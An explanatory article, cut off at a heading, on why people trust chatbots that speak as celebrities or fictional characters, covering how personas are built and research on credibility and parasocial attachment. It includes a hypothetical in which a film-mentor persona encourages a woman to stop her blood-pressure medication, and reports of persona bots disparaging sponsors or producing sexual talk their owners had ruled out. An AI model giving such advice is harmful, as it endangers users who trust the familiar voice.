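# Trust in AI that speaks as familiar characters and public figures

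## What does it mean for an AI to speak as someone people already know?

Chatbots can speak as figures the public already knows, such as film heroes, singers, athletes and dead scientists. A language model's *persona* is the identity it speaks as, made up of a name, a manner, a set of opinions and sometimes a voice or a face. A *familiar persona* copies a person or fictional character the listener already knew. Companies have sold such chatbots since the early 2020s, and people use them for entertainment, company and, quite often, advice.

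In an invented but ordinary case, a woman has spent some weeks talking with a chatbot that speaks as the old mentor from her favourite film. One evening she mentions that her blood-pressure tablets make her tired and asks whether she could stop taking them. The chatbot replies in the mentor's unhurried cadence, uses one of his sayings from the film, and tells her, in effect, that she knows her own body better than any physician does.

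A language model produced those words from the conversation so far and a description of the mentor that somebody had typed in. The reply is presented as the mentor's, but he is a character whom a screenwriter invented, an actor played and a studio owns, and none of them saw the question. It is much less clear who is responsible for the advice. It could be the firm that runs the app, the firm that trained the model or the user who wrote the description. The mentor is fictional and has no licence that could be revoked. When a doctor gives the same advice in person, she composes the words, gives them under her own name and is responsible for them if the patient has a stroke. With the chatbot, these roles are divided among different parties, but the listener still hears a single speaker.

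When the woman listens, she may be responding to *source credibility*, which is how expert and trustworthy a listener takes a speaker to be, apart from what the speaker says. The same remark about tablets carries more weight from a cardiologist than from a stranger on a bus.

A *parasocial relationship* is a lasting, one-sided bond that a person forms with a media figure who does not know them. In an interview for *Are AI-powered ‘virtual girlfriends’ fuelling parasocial relationships?* (Waite, 2023), the media psychologist David Giles places such bonds on a spectrum. A fan's tie to a video blogger who can read the fan's comments is partly parasocial, while a tie to a fictional character or a dead singer such as Elvis is entirely parasocial. A chatbot that speaks as the dead singer is hard to place on this spectrum because it can reply to the fan.

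*Borrowed trust* is trust that a listener feels for a figure and extends to words a model generated in that figure's name, voice or likeness. In the example, it is any extra weight the woman gives the reply because it seems to come from the mentor, compared with the same text from a nameless chatbot. An experimenter can try to measure that difference.

### How a persona is built

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text in front of it, and the software picks one according to those probabilities:

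p(next token | description of the persona, conversation so far)

A builder can shape the persona's words only by changing the text the model is given or by changing the model itself.

The easiest way to make a model speak as a character is to write an instruction, which the software places ahead of every conversation. The instruction might describe a gruff, retired sea captain who is fond of proverbs, and tell the model to stay in character. An invented character needs a good deal of back-story, but a famous figure's name may be almost enough, because the model has already processed the figure's films, interviews and fan writing during its original training. Building a character this way therefore takes minutes and no technical skill. According to an opinion column in The Star, a spokesperson for Character.AI, a platform where users write their own chatbot characters, said that users were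 creating hundreds of thousands of new characters every day.

Builders often add a few exchanges of sample dialogue, which give the model a pattern to continue. These examples convey sentence length, catchphrases and temper better than a list of adjectives does.

Retrieval brings in the figure's own writings. The software cuts books, talks and transcripts into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. It does the same to the user's question, finds the closest passages and copies them into the model's input. The reply can then draw on things the figure really said. But the search returns the closest passages even when none are relevant. The film mentor's archive, for example, is a screenplay, which is unlikely to cover blood pressure. A model without an instruction to decline will usually answer in the right voice anyway.

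In further training, the builder runs the figure's text through the model and adjusts its internal weights to make it more likely to predict each next word the figure used. The model then keeps the figure's manner without needing a long description. In 2023 the company Forever Voices trained OpenAI's GPT-4 on YouTube videos by Caryn Marjorie, an influencer with more than two million Snapchat followers, and sold the result, CarynAI, as a "virtual girlfriend" for a dollar a minute. Waite reports that soon after release, Marjorie's team was working to stop the bot from generating sexually explicit talk, which she had meant to be off limits. A model could learn how she speaks from her videos, but they probably contained few examples of her turning a fan down.

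A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. A speech model extracts the pitch, timbre and pacing from recordings of that person and can then read out any text in that voice. An animated face works in much the same way, with a second model moving the lips and brows in time with the audio. Both usually start from a reply that has already been written. A listener would recognise the voice and face first, but neither makes the persona's answers about tablets more accurate.

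### A fixed fake and a persona that answers

Public worry about synthetic celebrities began with fake videos. A fake clip of a film star praising a diet pill follows a written script. Every viewer hears the same words, and the star's lawyer can watch the clip and issue a denial.

An interactive persona has no script. The model generates a new reply for each user based on what that user has disclosed, and in most cases nobody else reads it. *Delphi's Dara Ladjevardian*, an interview published by the venture investor Sequoia Capital, includes an example. Ladjevardian, whose company Delphi makes AI copies of experts, tells an AI Arnold Schwarzenegger that he has only fifteen minutes a day to exercise. The reply recommends one or two sets of push-ups, reverse lunges and lying leg raises, with short rests. The advice is reasonable, but Schwarzenegger did not hear the question, and he will not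 hear it if the next user asks for exercises to do with a bad knee.

Unlike a fixed video, a persona can also start the conversation. The columnist in The Star planned an imaginary heist with an AI copy of the dancer Maddie Ziegler. A day later, the columnist received an email with a new message from "Maddie" asking, with an expletive, where the columnist had gone.

The difference also matters for consent. A star can read an advertisement's lines before approving it, but has to approve an interactive persona before its replies exist. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched a set of celebrity chatbots in September 2023, and within days they were making remarks that the stars probably would not have approved in advance. Sternlicht (2023), in *Meta’s AI characters played by celebrities like Charli D’Amelio and Tom Brady*, reported that the characters were disparaging products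 and sponsors that the real stars work with.

### Who gave permission, and who chose the words

Familiar personas differ in whether anyone agreed to them and in how much of the content a human supplied. A model writes the individual replies in every row of the table, so the last column lists the people who shaped those replies.

| Kind of persona | Who gave permission | Who shaped the words |
|---|---|---|
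| Licensed celebrity | The celebrity, by contract | The company that wrote the character |
| Expert who sells a copy | The expert | The expert, through the source material |
| User-made copy of a real person | Nobody | The user who wrote the description |
| Fictional character | The studio or publisher, if anyone asked | The original writers, then whoever built the bot |
| Dead person | An estate or other rights holder, if anyone asked | Whoever picked the writings and instructions |
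| Religious figure | Nobody is in a position to | The developer who picked the scriptures |

Meta's celebrity characters were an unusual form of licensing, because the celebrities lent their faces to fictional people. Kendall Jenner became Billie, a "ride-or-die companion", and Tom Brady became Bru, a sports debater. Meta compared them to actors playing roles in a film, according to Fortune (2023), which noted that younger users might miss the distinction. The comparison is loose, since a film actor knows the lines and can object to them. The invented jobs also did not always match what the celebrity was known for. Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) lists the chef Roy Choi as a sous chef who gives culinary tips, but the basketball player Chris Paul as a professional golfer who helps users with their stroke.

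Experts who sell AI copies of themselves come closest to having chosen the words. Ladjevardian described Delphi's product to Net Influencer as "a digital version of your mind", trained on the expert's own content, and the company's users include coaches, consultants and doctors. Fast Company (2025) found Schwarzenegger on the service, along with the financial adviser Codie Sanchez, the sex therapist Vanessa Marin and the wellness coach Koya Webb. Customers can type to the copies or call them for advice. FutureParty's *Delphi Programs Expert “Digital Minds”* reports that experts pay up to $2,499 a month, may charge for sessions and keep roughly 85% of the proceeds. Deepak Chopra, the alternative-medicine author, who also has an AI twin, spoke to Fortune (2024) about reaching a billion people. Some executives have copies too, including Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Eric Yuan,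 the head of Zoom. Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) describes company chiefs sending theirs to investor calls or letting new employees question them about company culture.

The Ziegler bot is user-made. Character.AI's terms of service prohibit impersonating real people, but users were doing it daily when the columnist looked, and the site had several Ziegler bots. One creator had described her Ziegler bot as funny, sarcastic and a little flirty. A stranger's description of a young woman's personality therefore set the bot's tone, and there was no sign that Ziegler had agreed to any of it.

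A fictional character has a personality but cannot give permission to use it. Megatron, the villain of the Transformers franchise, has no views of his own, but his owner can license him. The speech-synthesis company ElevenLabs offers his voice in its catalogue, and its *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed* invites customers to request such voices directly from the rights holders. The catalogue also includes Stan Lee and the singer Celia Cruz, both dead, and the actor Michael Caine, who is alive. The A.V. Club's *Michael Caine and Liza Minnelli give AI company greenlight* distinguishes Caine and Minnelli, who could give permission themselves, from others on the list, such as Babe Ruth and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who could not. The law on which heirs or studios may do so for them varies from place to place.

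A licensed voice, such as Oppenheimer's, is also only part of a persona. When a customer types a script for an advertisement, a person has chosen the words and the recording is fixed. The customer can also connect the voice to a chat model, which then answers questions in Oppenheimer's voice.

Religious figures such as Jesus and the Buddha have no estate to consult, so whoever builds a chatbot that speaks as one of them has to decide which texts and translations it should draw on. Believers have argued over those choices for centuries, but users see only the chatbot's answers, not which choices the builder made.

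### From Meta's celebrity cast to late 2026

In 2023, Meta became the first of the largest technology companies to put familiar faces on chatbots for a mass audience. It launched 28 characters, some with celebrity faces, on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and wrote that "interacting with them should feel like talking to familiar people". The reception was poor. Fans could not tell whether the AI or the celebrity was talking, as The Decoder's *Kendall Jenner becomes "Billie"* describes, and the characters' false names added to the confusion. Futurism called the presentation bewildering. Meta dropped the characters in less than a year, although it had reportedly paid top creators as much as $5 million, according to Business Insider's *Meta scraps celebrity AI chatbots after less than a year* (2024). It turned to AI Studio, a tool that lets users build their own bots.

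Licensed voices came later and have lasted better so far. ElevenLabs opened its Iconic Marketplace in November 2025 with the voices of Michael Caine and more than 25 others, including the poet Maya Angelou and the computing pioneer Alan Turing. It has since added David Hasselhoff and Cobra Commander, the terrorist leader from G.I. Joe, according to its marketplace listing.

The voices and animated faces that once made celebrity chatbots expensive are becoming standard features. Meta has returned to them for its personal assistant, Muse, announcing speech and expressive avatars for the app in November 2026 (*Give Your Muse a Voice*, 2026). Users in the United States can choose among hundreds of voices, and the avatar's expression changes with the conversation, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Meta’s Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode*.

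The best figures on use come from Character.AI, because it went bankrupt and its chief executive had to describe the business under oath. According to that declaration, reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026), about 12 million people use the platform each month, and active users spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on it, which is a lot for any app. The 12 million includes people who talk to invented characters as well as those who talk to imitations of real people. The company also began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in October 2025 and later ended it, and Rijo notes that it is unclear from the filing whether the figures date from before or after that change.

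Investors valued Character.AI at more than a billion dollars in March 2023. In October 2024, a Florida mother filed the first lawsuit over a teenager's death after long conversations with the company's characters, naming the company, its founders and Google as defendants (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

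Character.ai will probably survive under another owner. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million for the platform, its brand and its models. Disney, which owns many of the characters people might want to talk to, is paying $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court in Delaware has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8. If it approves them, adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts of users under 18 will not transfer to the new owner.

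## Why do people take advice from figures they know?

The woman who asked a film mentor about her tablets may have listened to him because she found him credible, believing that he was wise and would not mislead her. Or she may have grown attached to him over many viewings of the film and taken his advice as she would a friend's.

Researchers have studied credibility mainly by presenting the same text under different names, and attachment mainly by asking audiences how they feel about people they see on screen. Nearly all of this work concerns human speakers and the characters they play. Credibility and attachment often go together, but they suggest different audience responses when a film hero talks about blood pressure.

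### The same article under two names

Early studies of prestige showed people a statement with a name beside it and asked whether they agreed. Someone who agreed might have been deferring to the name without changing their mind about the subject. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) avoided this problem by asking for opinions separately, with no name on the question.

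The subjects were students in a history course at Yale. Five days before the experiment, they filled in what looked like a national opinion survey. It mixed the important questions with unrelated ones and included questions about how much they trusted each of a long list of authors and publications. One of the experimenters then visited the class as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets of four short articles. The articles covered whether shops should keep selling antihistamines without a prescription, whether engineers could yet build an atomic submarine, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas.

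Each article came in a version for and a version against, and each version carried a trusted name in some booklets and a distrusted one in others. The submarine article, for example, was attributed either to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist whose voice is now available under licence, or to Pravda, the Soviet newspaper. About 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1% for Pravda.

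The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which a student moved towards the article's position and subtracted those in which a student moved away. The net change was 23.0% of cases when the article carried a trusted name and 6.6% when it carried a distrusted one. The name therefore affected whether students accepted the argument, but it had no visible effect on how well they learned the facts. They answered an average of 3.36 of four quiz questions correctly with a trusted source and 3.26 with a distrusted one.

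The effect varied considerably by topic. Oppenheimer shifted a net 36% of his readers and Pravda none. On antihistamines, the topic closest to the woman's tablets, a medical journal shifted 22.6% and a popular picture magazine 13.3%. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist had slightly more effect than Fortune magazine. Each percentage comes from about 30 readers, so the differences between topics could easily be chance.

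A more serious limitation is that nobody read the articles without a named source. Hovland and Weiss could not tell whether Oppenheimer's name had made the argument more convincing or Pravda's had made it less so, though they leaned towards the second explanation. To measure borrowed trust, a study would need to compare a trusted name with no name. That difference is probably smaller than the difference between a trusted name and a distrusted one.

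Four weeks later the students answered the same questions again, without warning. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, which left the two almost level. Hovland and Weiss thought that people forget an argument at the same rate whoever made it, but gradually stop connecting it with its source, so distrust no longer keeps them from accepting it. Among students who had at first disagreed with a distrusted source, 93% could name it right after reading, but only 55% could a month later.

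The *sleeper effect* is a delayed increase in how persuasive people find a message from a source they distrust. It has proved hard to reproduce. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, did not find it in seven replications with 656 participants. The encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects* cites a 2004 synthesis by Kumkale and Albarracín, who concluded that the effect occurs reliably only under certain conditions, such as when people think hard about the message as they receive it.

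Gillig and Greenwald observed that a trusted source's influence fades, at least among people who were not prepared to argue back. This fading matters more for familiar personas, and it suggests that a known name has its greatest effect soon after the advice. It offers little protection to a woman deciding whether to take tonight's tablet.

### What listeners look for in a speaker

Credibility has several parts, and a speaker can have one without the others. In 1990, the advertising researcher Roobina Ohanian published a questionnaire that measures a celebrity's *expertise*, *trustworthiness* and *attractiveness* separately. Respondents rate the celebrity on scales between opposites, such as "expert" and "not an expert" or "dependable" and "undependable". The film mentor would probably score well on trustworthiness and attractiveness. He has no medical expertise, but a viewer who remembers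 him as generally wise may credit him with some.

Attractiveness fits awkwardly in the group because good looks are not evidence that a claim is true. In their chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences* (Forster, 2023), Juha Munnukka and Hanna Reinikainen describe a separate line of research in which attractiveness means that a speaker is familiar, likeable and similar to the listener. Attractiveness in this sense is close to attachment.

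*Meta-analysis of social media influencer impact* (Han and Balabanis, 2023) averaged results from 53 articles, giving more weight to larger studies. People's attitude to a brand had a correlation of 0.57 with how trustworthy they found the influencer promoting it, 0.53 with the influencer's expertise and 0.45 with the influencer's attractiveness. These correlations are strong by the standards of social psychology, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

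They are also probably too high as estimates of credibility's effect. Most of the studies were surveys in which the same person rated both the influencer and the brand, and fans tend to rate both highly, whichever opinion came first. Each average comes from only a handful of studies, so a few more could change the order of the three components.

According to the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, people who have both the motivation and the ability to think about a message mostly weigh its arguments. People who lack either rely more on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is famous or seems to be an expert.

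In a well-known 1983 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and David Schumann showed students an advertisement for a made-up brand of disposable razor. It featured either famous athletes or ordinary people, and gave either strong or weak reasons to buy. Some students expected to choose a razor to take home, and they paid more attention to the reasons. The athletes had more influence on the other students.

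Fame can still sway people when the stakes are high because, under the model, careful thought requires ability as well as motivation. The woman with the tablets has every reason to think carefully, since she could have a stroke, but she may know nothing about how the drug works or what happens when a patient stops it. Unlike a razor buyer, who can judge a claim about blades, she has little to go on apart from who is speaking and how sure he sounds.

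### Fit, and what a celebrity passes on

Advertising researchers use *fit* to mean the match between what a figure is known for and what the figure is speaking about. A tennis champion is a good fit for rackets but not for guitars. Fit may matter because people use a source when it helps them get something right, as a champion's opinion of rackets does. Another possible explanation is that people absorb a message more easily when it agrees with what they already associate with the speaker.

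In 1989, the anthropologist Grant McCracken proposed a broader account, in which a celebrity accumulates meanings over a career from roles, interviews and public events. An advertisement attaches those meanings to a product, and the buyer acquires them by owning or using it. For example, an actor who has spent twenty years playing rugged loners can make a watch seem rugged, and the man who buys it hopes to seem rugged too.

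In McCracken's account, it hardly matters whether a figure's meaning comes from their life or from a script. Munnukka and Reinikainen cite research by Nurit Tal-Or and Yael Papirman showing that audiences judge actors by the characters they play. An actor best known as a television surgeon may therefore seem to have some medical authority without having studied medicine. The same could apply to a chatbot that speaks as the surgeon, since its apparent medical training is also fictional.

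Little direct evidence supports this transfer. Munnukka and Reinikainen found no empirical studies of how an audience's bond with a celebrity or influencer affects it.

### How well celebrity endorsement works

Researchers have pooled 46 experiments on celebrity endorsement, published up to April 2016, with 10,357 participants between them. Each experiment compared a product or cause that had a real celebrity's backing with the same thing backed by someone else or by nobody. The pooled results use a standard measure of difference:

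d = (average rating with the celebrity − average rating without) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

A d of 0 means the celebrity made no difference. The overall d was 0.04, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.17, so celebrities had no detectable effect on average. They did not reliably raise awareness of a product or people's intention to buy it.

The average combines comparisons with very different results. A celebrity endorsement improved attitudes to the product by 0.24 compared with no endorsement, which is a small effect. It did worse, by 0.44, than a quality seal or an award, which are impersonal signs that somebody has checked the product.

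The choice of celebrity and the type of endorsement mattered more. The statistical model predicted the most favourable effect, 0.90, for a male actor who suited an unfamiliar product and simply appeared with it. It predicted an effect of −0.58 for a female actor who did not suit the product and openly recommended it. The researchers attributed the gap between men and women to the greater prestige and expertise that audiences grant male speakers, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

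Endorsers who openly recommended a product were less effective than those who were just seen with it, probably because an open recommendation reminds people that somebody is trying to persuade them. A chatbot that tells a user to skip her tablets is making about as open a recommendation as possible, but she may be less guarded than someone seeing an advertisement because she asked for its opinion.

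These experiments provide limited evidence about why people take advice. Almost all used printed advertisements or something similar and measured the effect immediately. They recorded people's intentions but seldom their behavior, and few concerned health or politics.

Newer work has concentrated on influencers. Moji Barari, Eisend and Jain (2025), in *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers*, pooled 135 experiments that compared influencers with other kinds of brand endorsement, and found significant effects on both engagement and purchasing. The evidence that fit between endorser and product matters seems weaker for influencers than for celebrities. Han and Balabanis found four experiments on whether fit improves attitudes to the product, and the average correlation was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. The one survey on the same question gave 0.86, but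 a gap that large probably reflects the survey method more than the effect of fit.

### Attachment to someone who has never met you

A listener can judge a speaker's credibility in seconds, but attachment takes longer to form. Forster traces research on attachment to a 1956 paper by Donald Horton and Richard Wohl, who wanted to know why television viewers felt close to newsreaders and show hosts they had never met.

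Tilo Hartmann, who wrote the handbook's chapter on the subject, describes how a host would greet the viewers at home, ask them something, pause for about as long as an answer would take, and carry on as if they had given the expected one. Viewers who went along imagined their half of the conversation. Horton and Wohl called the result a "simulacrum of conversational give-and-take". The host controlled the whole exchange and could not hear the viewers.

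*Parasocial interaction* now refers to the feeling of being in a real exchange while watching a programme. A parasocial relationship lasts after the programme ends. Either can occur without the other. A viewer can feel that a newsreader is addressing her personally but not care about him the next day, and a reader can miss a character from a novel who never addressed her.

Munnukka and Reinikainen describe several theories of how the relationship forms. According to one, people get better at predicting a figure the longer they watch, and come to like someone they can predict. According to another, people have only one set of social habits, learned from family, friends and neighbours, and they also apply it to figures on a screen.

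The pooled celebrity experiments fit this explanation, but only indirectly. Actors were more effective endorsers than models, musicians and television hosts. This may be because audiences spend many hours watching actors, often in the same role for years, and come to feel they know them.

### Measuring the bond

Nearly all of the evidence on attachment comes from questionnaires, which have not always measured the same thing. Karl Erik Rosengren and colleagues published the first scale in 1976, for Swedish schoolchildren. Two of its three items asked about moments during a programme, such as feeling that somebody on screen was speaking directly to the child, and the third asked whether people in the programme came to seem like old friends. The scale therefore combined parasocial interaction, measured by the first two items, and parasocial relationships, measured by the third, in a single score.

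That confusion persisted in the most popular later questionnaire, the Parasocial Interaction Scale, which Alan Rubin and colleagues introduced in 1985. Despite its name, it also includes questions one might ask about a friend, such as whether the figure seems natural and down to earth. Hartmann and Charlotte Goldhoorn's narrower six-item scale, from 2011, measures whether viewers felt, while watching, that the performer was aware of them, paid attention to them and reacted to them. The handbook's chapter on methods reviews 21 scales.

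A low score is also hard to interpret. Forster points out that a viewer who dislikes a character and one who barely knows him can both score near the bottom, even though the first may have strong feelings about him. Several contributors to the handbook add that some studies drew conclusions about parasocial relationships when they had actually measured liking or perceived similarity.

### Why a liked figure meets less resistance

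People often resist advice because they can tell that somebody wants to change their behaviour. Psychologists use the term *reactance* for when people feel pressure on their freedom to choose and push back, sometimes by doing the opposite. This is a common problem in health campaigns, where the audience can tell within seconds that they are about to be lectured.

Emily Moyer-Gusé's 2008 *entertainment overcoming resistance model* explains how a liked figure might reduce people's resistance to persuasion. When a message comes in a story, or from a character the audience cares about, people become involved with the character and feel less pressured, so they argue back less and accept more of the message. In this model, the bond removes some of the listener's reasons for resisting the advice without adding any reason to believe it, so it could help bad advice as much as good.

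Munnukka and Reinikainen report some support for the model among influencers' followers. Priska Breves and colleagues found in 2021 that followers who saw an influencer more as a friend trusted the influencer more and were more open to the endorsements. Disclosing a sponsor normally makes people more resistant, but a few other studies found that a strong bond reduced this resistance, and in some cases the overall effect of disclosure was positive.

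*Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships* (Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier, 2020), the broadest summary of this research, pooled 120 studies from four decades. Stronger parasocial relationships correlated strongly with greater persuasion. Parasocial interaction and parasocial relationships were only moderately correlated, which supports treating them as separate, but they did not differ in how strongly they correlated with persuasion.

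Tukachinsky and colleagues also found no significant relationship between social deficiencies and the strength of parasocial bonds, which counts against the common belief that these bonds are a substitute for company. The bonds were instead linked to what brings people together in ordinary life, such as a sense of being alike. So there is little reason to assume that only isolated people would take a film mentor's advice to heart.

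The field has grown quickly. Schramm, Liebers and colleagues (2024), in *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters*, counted 281 studies in English and German from 2016 to 2020 alone. Forster and her co-authors note that for decades researchers mostly surveyed people once, about bonds that already existed. More surveys of this kind will not settle the main question of whether the bond causes the persuasion. A viewer who likes a fitness presenter and follows her advice may have become fond of her because the advice worked. Experiments avoid this problem but have to create a bond in an hour or so, while real ones take months or years to form. Researchers have only recently begun to follow the same viewers over time.

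Reinikainen and colleagues found in 2021 that when followers felt an influencer had betrayed them, their bond with the influencer weakened and they had less trust in a brand the influencer had previously endorsed.

### Where credibility and attachment disagree

Credibility and attachment are hard to separate because each seems to strengthen the other. PsyPost's *Parasocial relations can enhance social media influencers' persuasive power, study suggests* describes a study by Delia Cristina Balaban and colleagues, which found that followers with a stronger bond to an influencer also thought the influencer more credible, and that those who thought the influencer more credible were more likely to intend to buy. Munnukka and Reinikainen cite other researchers who think credibility comes before the bond, and others who treat the two as parallel. The results of a single survey can usually fit any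 of these accounts.

Explanations based on expertise and on affection differ most clearly over advice outside the figure's field. Suppose a tennis champion advises a fan on her serve and then on her pension. If the fan listens because the champion is an expert, the pension advice should carry little extra weight, but if she listens because she has long adored the champion, the change of subject need not matter.

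Credibility depends on both expertise and honesty, but only expertise is tied to a subject. A fan could reasonably think that a champion would never lie to her about anything, so the champion's credibility should weaken outside their field without disappearing. An honest person can still be wrong about pensions, though listeners can easily forget this when they trust the speaker.

The available evidence suggests that attachment to a figure carries over from one subject to another. According to Munnukka and Reinikainen, a 2017 study by Jennifer Edson Escalas and James Bettman found that people with stronger bonds to a celebrity are more likely to overlook a poor match between the celebrity and a product. Joe Phua and colleagues also found that the strength of the bond changed how much the match mattered. Both studies concern products, however, and people who overlook a poor match there might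 be stricter about medical advice.

A direct test would vary both people's attachment to a figure and the figure's expertise on the topic. Experimenters could recruit devoted fans of a figure and people who know the figure but are indifferent, then give everyone the same advice, either in the figure's name or with no name. Half of the advice would fall within the figure's field and half outside it.

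If only expertise matters, the extra acceptance that a figure's name produces should shrink by about the same amount in both groups when the advice is outside the figure's field. If attachment also matters, it should shrink less among the fans. Measuring this effect requires a condition with no name, which Hovland and Weiss lacked.

Celebrities' medical advice is a common example of people speaking outside their field. In the BMJ in 2013, Steven Hoffman and Charlie Tan reviewed explanations for its influence from economics, marketing, psychology and sociology. Some explanations concern credibility. People take a celebrity's endorsement as a sign that one treatment is better than its rivals, and they assume that someone successful in one area is competent in others. Other explanations are closer to attachment, such as people wanting to follow those who match how they see themselves. Hoffman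 and Tan also described processes that require neither credibility nor attachment, including herd behaviour and the spread of advice through networks of friends.

Their review explains why celebrity advice could work, but does not measure how often patients act on it. The social processes are also less relevant to a private chat. When a famous actor announces a medical test on television, millions of people hear about it together and discuss it. The woman with the tablets is alone with the mentor, so she has no crowd to follow and no friend to tell her that the idea is foolish.

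### A figure that answers back

Horton and Wohl's theory of parasocial interaction depends on the performer being unable to hear the audience. Hartmann argues that a conversation with a chatbot is not parasocial interaction, because the chatbot does respond and the user is not imagining a reply. He would leave the subject to researchers who study how people interact with computers.

A fan who talks to a chatbot version of Elvis Presley is right that something is answering her, and is mistaken only if she feels that it is Elvis. Hartmann lists three illusions that followers of online performers may have, namely that they are in a two-way exchange, that the performer is speaking to them personally, and that the closeness is mutual. With the chatbot, the exchange is real and the reply is addressed to her. But Elvis takes no part in it, and her closeness to him is as one-sided as it was when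 she had only his records.

Studies of live performers show that people can feel a sense of contact after very little response. Tim Wulf and colleagues had a video game streamer on Twitch thank viewers by username, thank them as a group or not address them. Viewers thanked by username felt most strongly that they were in an exchange with the streamer, and those thanked as a group felt it more than those who were not addressed. Yue Dai and Joseph Walther found that people felt closer to an online performer after watching the performer answer somebody else.

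A streamer with 50,000 followers has time to reply to only a few of them and will forget most of what they said. Software can reply to all of them, and a persona that stores its past conversations can bring up a user's bad knee, her sister's wedding or her last appointment. Fans normally know far more about a figure than the figure knows about them. With such a persona, the knowledge appears to go both ways, so attachment should grow faster and deeper than it does with a television host. However, the human studies measured feelings of closeness and did not test whether people took more advice.

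The effect on credibility is harder to predict. A user can question a persona, unlike a poster, and a few confused answers about blood pressure might make her stop seeing it as an authority. Fluent answers might make it seem more authoritative, whether or not they were correct. Replies about her own situation should also give her more reason to think about the content. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, this makes the speaker's identity matter less, provided that she knows enough to judge what it says.

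Regular contact could also slow the decline in agreement with trusted sources that Hovland and Weiss observed. They thought agreement fell mainly because readers forgot what the article had argued. Their students read each article once, whereas a persona can repeat earlier advice in the same voice whenever the user comes back.

Memory would complicate the experiment on fans as well. A mentor who remembers that the woman had a dizzy spell last week can give advice that suits her case better, and he also sounds more like a friend. If she follows his advice, an experimenter still has to find out whether she was persuaded by its better fit or by his seeming like a friend.

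## Does the trust carry over when an AI does the talking?

Trust sometimes carries over, judging by how people rate the speaker. In a few experiments, adults rated an AI that either did or did not look or sound like somebody they knew. People found a copied professor more trustworthy than a stranger. A copied Elon Musk appealed to viewers who already liked him and put off those who disliked him. But cloned voices of online video makers and famous faces on a voting tool made almost no difference.

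To isolate borrowed trust, an experiment must have the familiar and unfamiliar speakers use the same words and be equally fluent, lifelike and well informed. This is harder than changing the name on an article, as Hovland and Weiss did, because faces and voices differ in many ways at once.

### A professor, a doctor and an actress

The clearest gain in trust came from an AI copy of a teacher the participants knew. In *Exploring Familiarity and Knowledgeability in Conversational Virtual Agents*, Yang, Guo and Mousas (2026) had people talk with AI characters in virtual reality. One character looked and sounded like Robert Howard, a professor of game development at Purdue University, and another had a generic appearance. Both characters had the same knowledge of game development, but participants rated the one modelled on Howard as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likeable, according to Purdue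 Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find 'familiar' AI-powered virtual agents trusted more*.

The two characters had identical knowledge, so the participants were wrong to think Howard's double had more. They seem to have credited the software with Howard's own knowledge. It is less clear whether they were responding to his expertise or to their fondness for him, because he was both a specialist in the subject and somebody they knew. His double might have lost its advantage on a topic outside his field, such as pensions. The generic character was also a weak comparison, since nothing about it suggested expertise. An unknown professor with a name and a title might have come closer to the double.

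An experiment in Russia varied expertise more directly by cloning the voices of two famous people, a doctor who supports COVID-19 vaccination and an actress who opposes it. According to HSE, the university where the researchers work, 61 people listened to the clones while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Half of the listeners supported vaccination and half opposed it. The clones sometimes contradicted the real speakers' views, with the doctor's clone calling vaccination unnecessary and the actress's clone urging people to get vaccinated.

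Listeners found the doctor's statements more persuasive, authoritative and trustworthy, whatever they thought of vaccines. They were also more willing to share the doctor's statements with friends. Brain recordings suggest that they had firmer expectations of the doctor. When the doctor spoke against vaccination, the recordings showed an *N400*, an electrical response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a person hears something that does not fit the context. The response was much weaker or absent when the actress spoke in favour. Listeners gave the doctor higher ratings even though they registered the contradiction.

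These findings rest on one doctor and one actress, who differ in voice, manner and reputation as well as in medical knowledge. Both were famous, so the experiment could not show how either would compare with a stranger. The researchers' pilot also had different results. *ERP Correlates of the Semantic Violations in the Deepfakes Containing Disinformation* (Monahhova, Morozova and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 people with cloned voices of a doctor and a COVID sceptic. Ratings depended on both the speaker and the listener's *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. That trait hardly mattered among the 61 people in the larger experiment. In the pilot, supporters of vaccination reacted to the sceptic's change of position and opponents reacted to the doctor's, but this pattern did not recur in the larger experiment.

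The ratings are easier to believe than the brain data because they agree with decades of research on human speakers. People find a doctor more convincing than an actress on a medical subject, and they apparently still do when software generates the voice.

### People who liked Elon Musk, and people who did not

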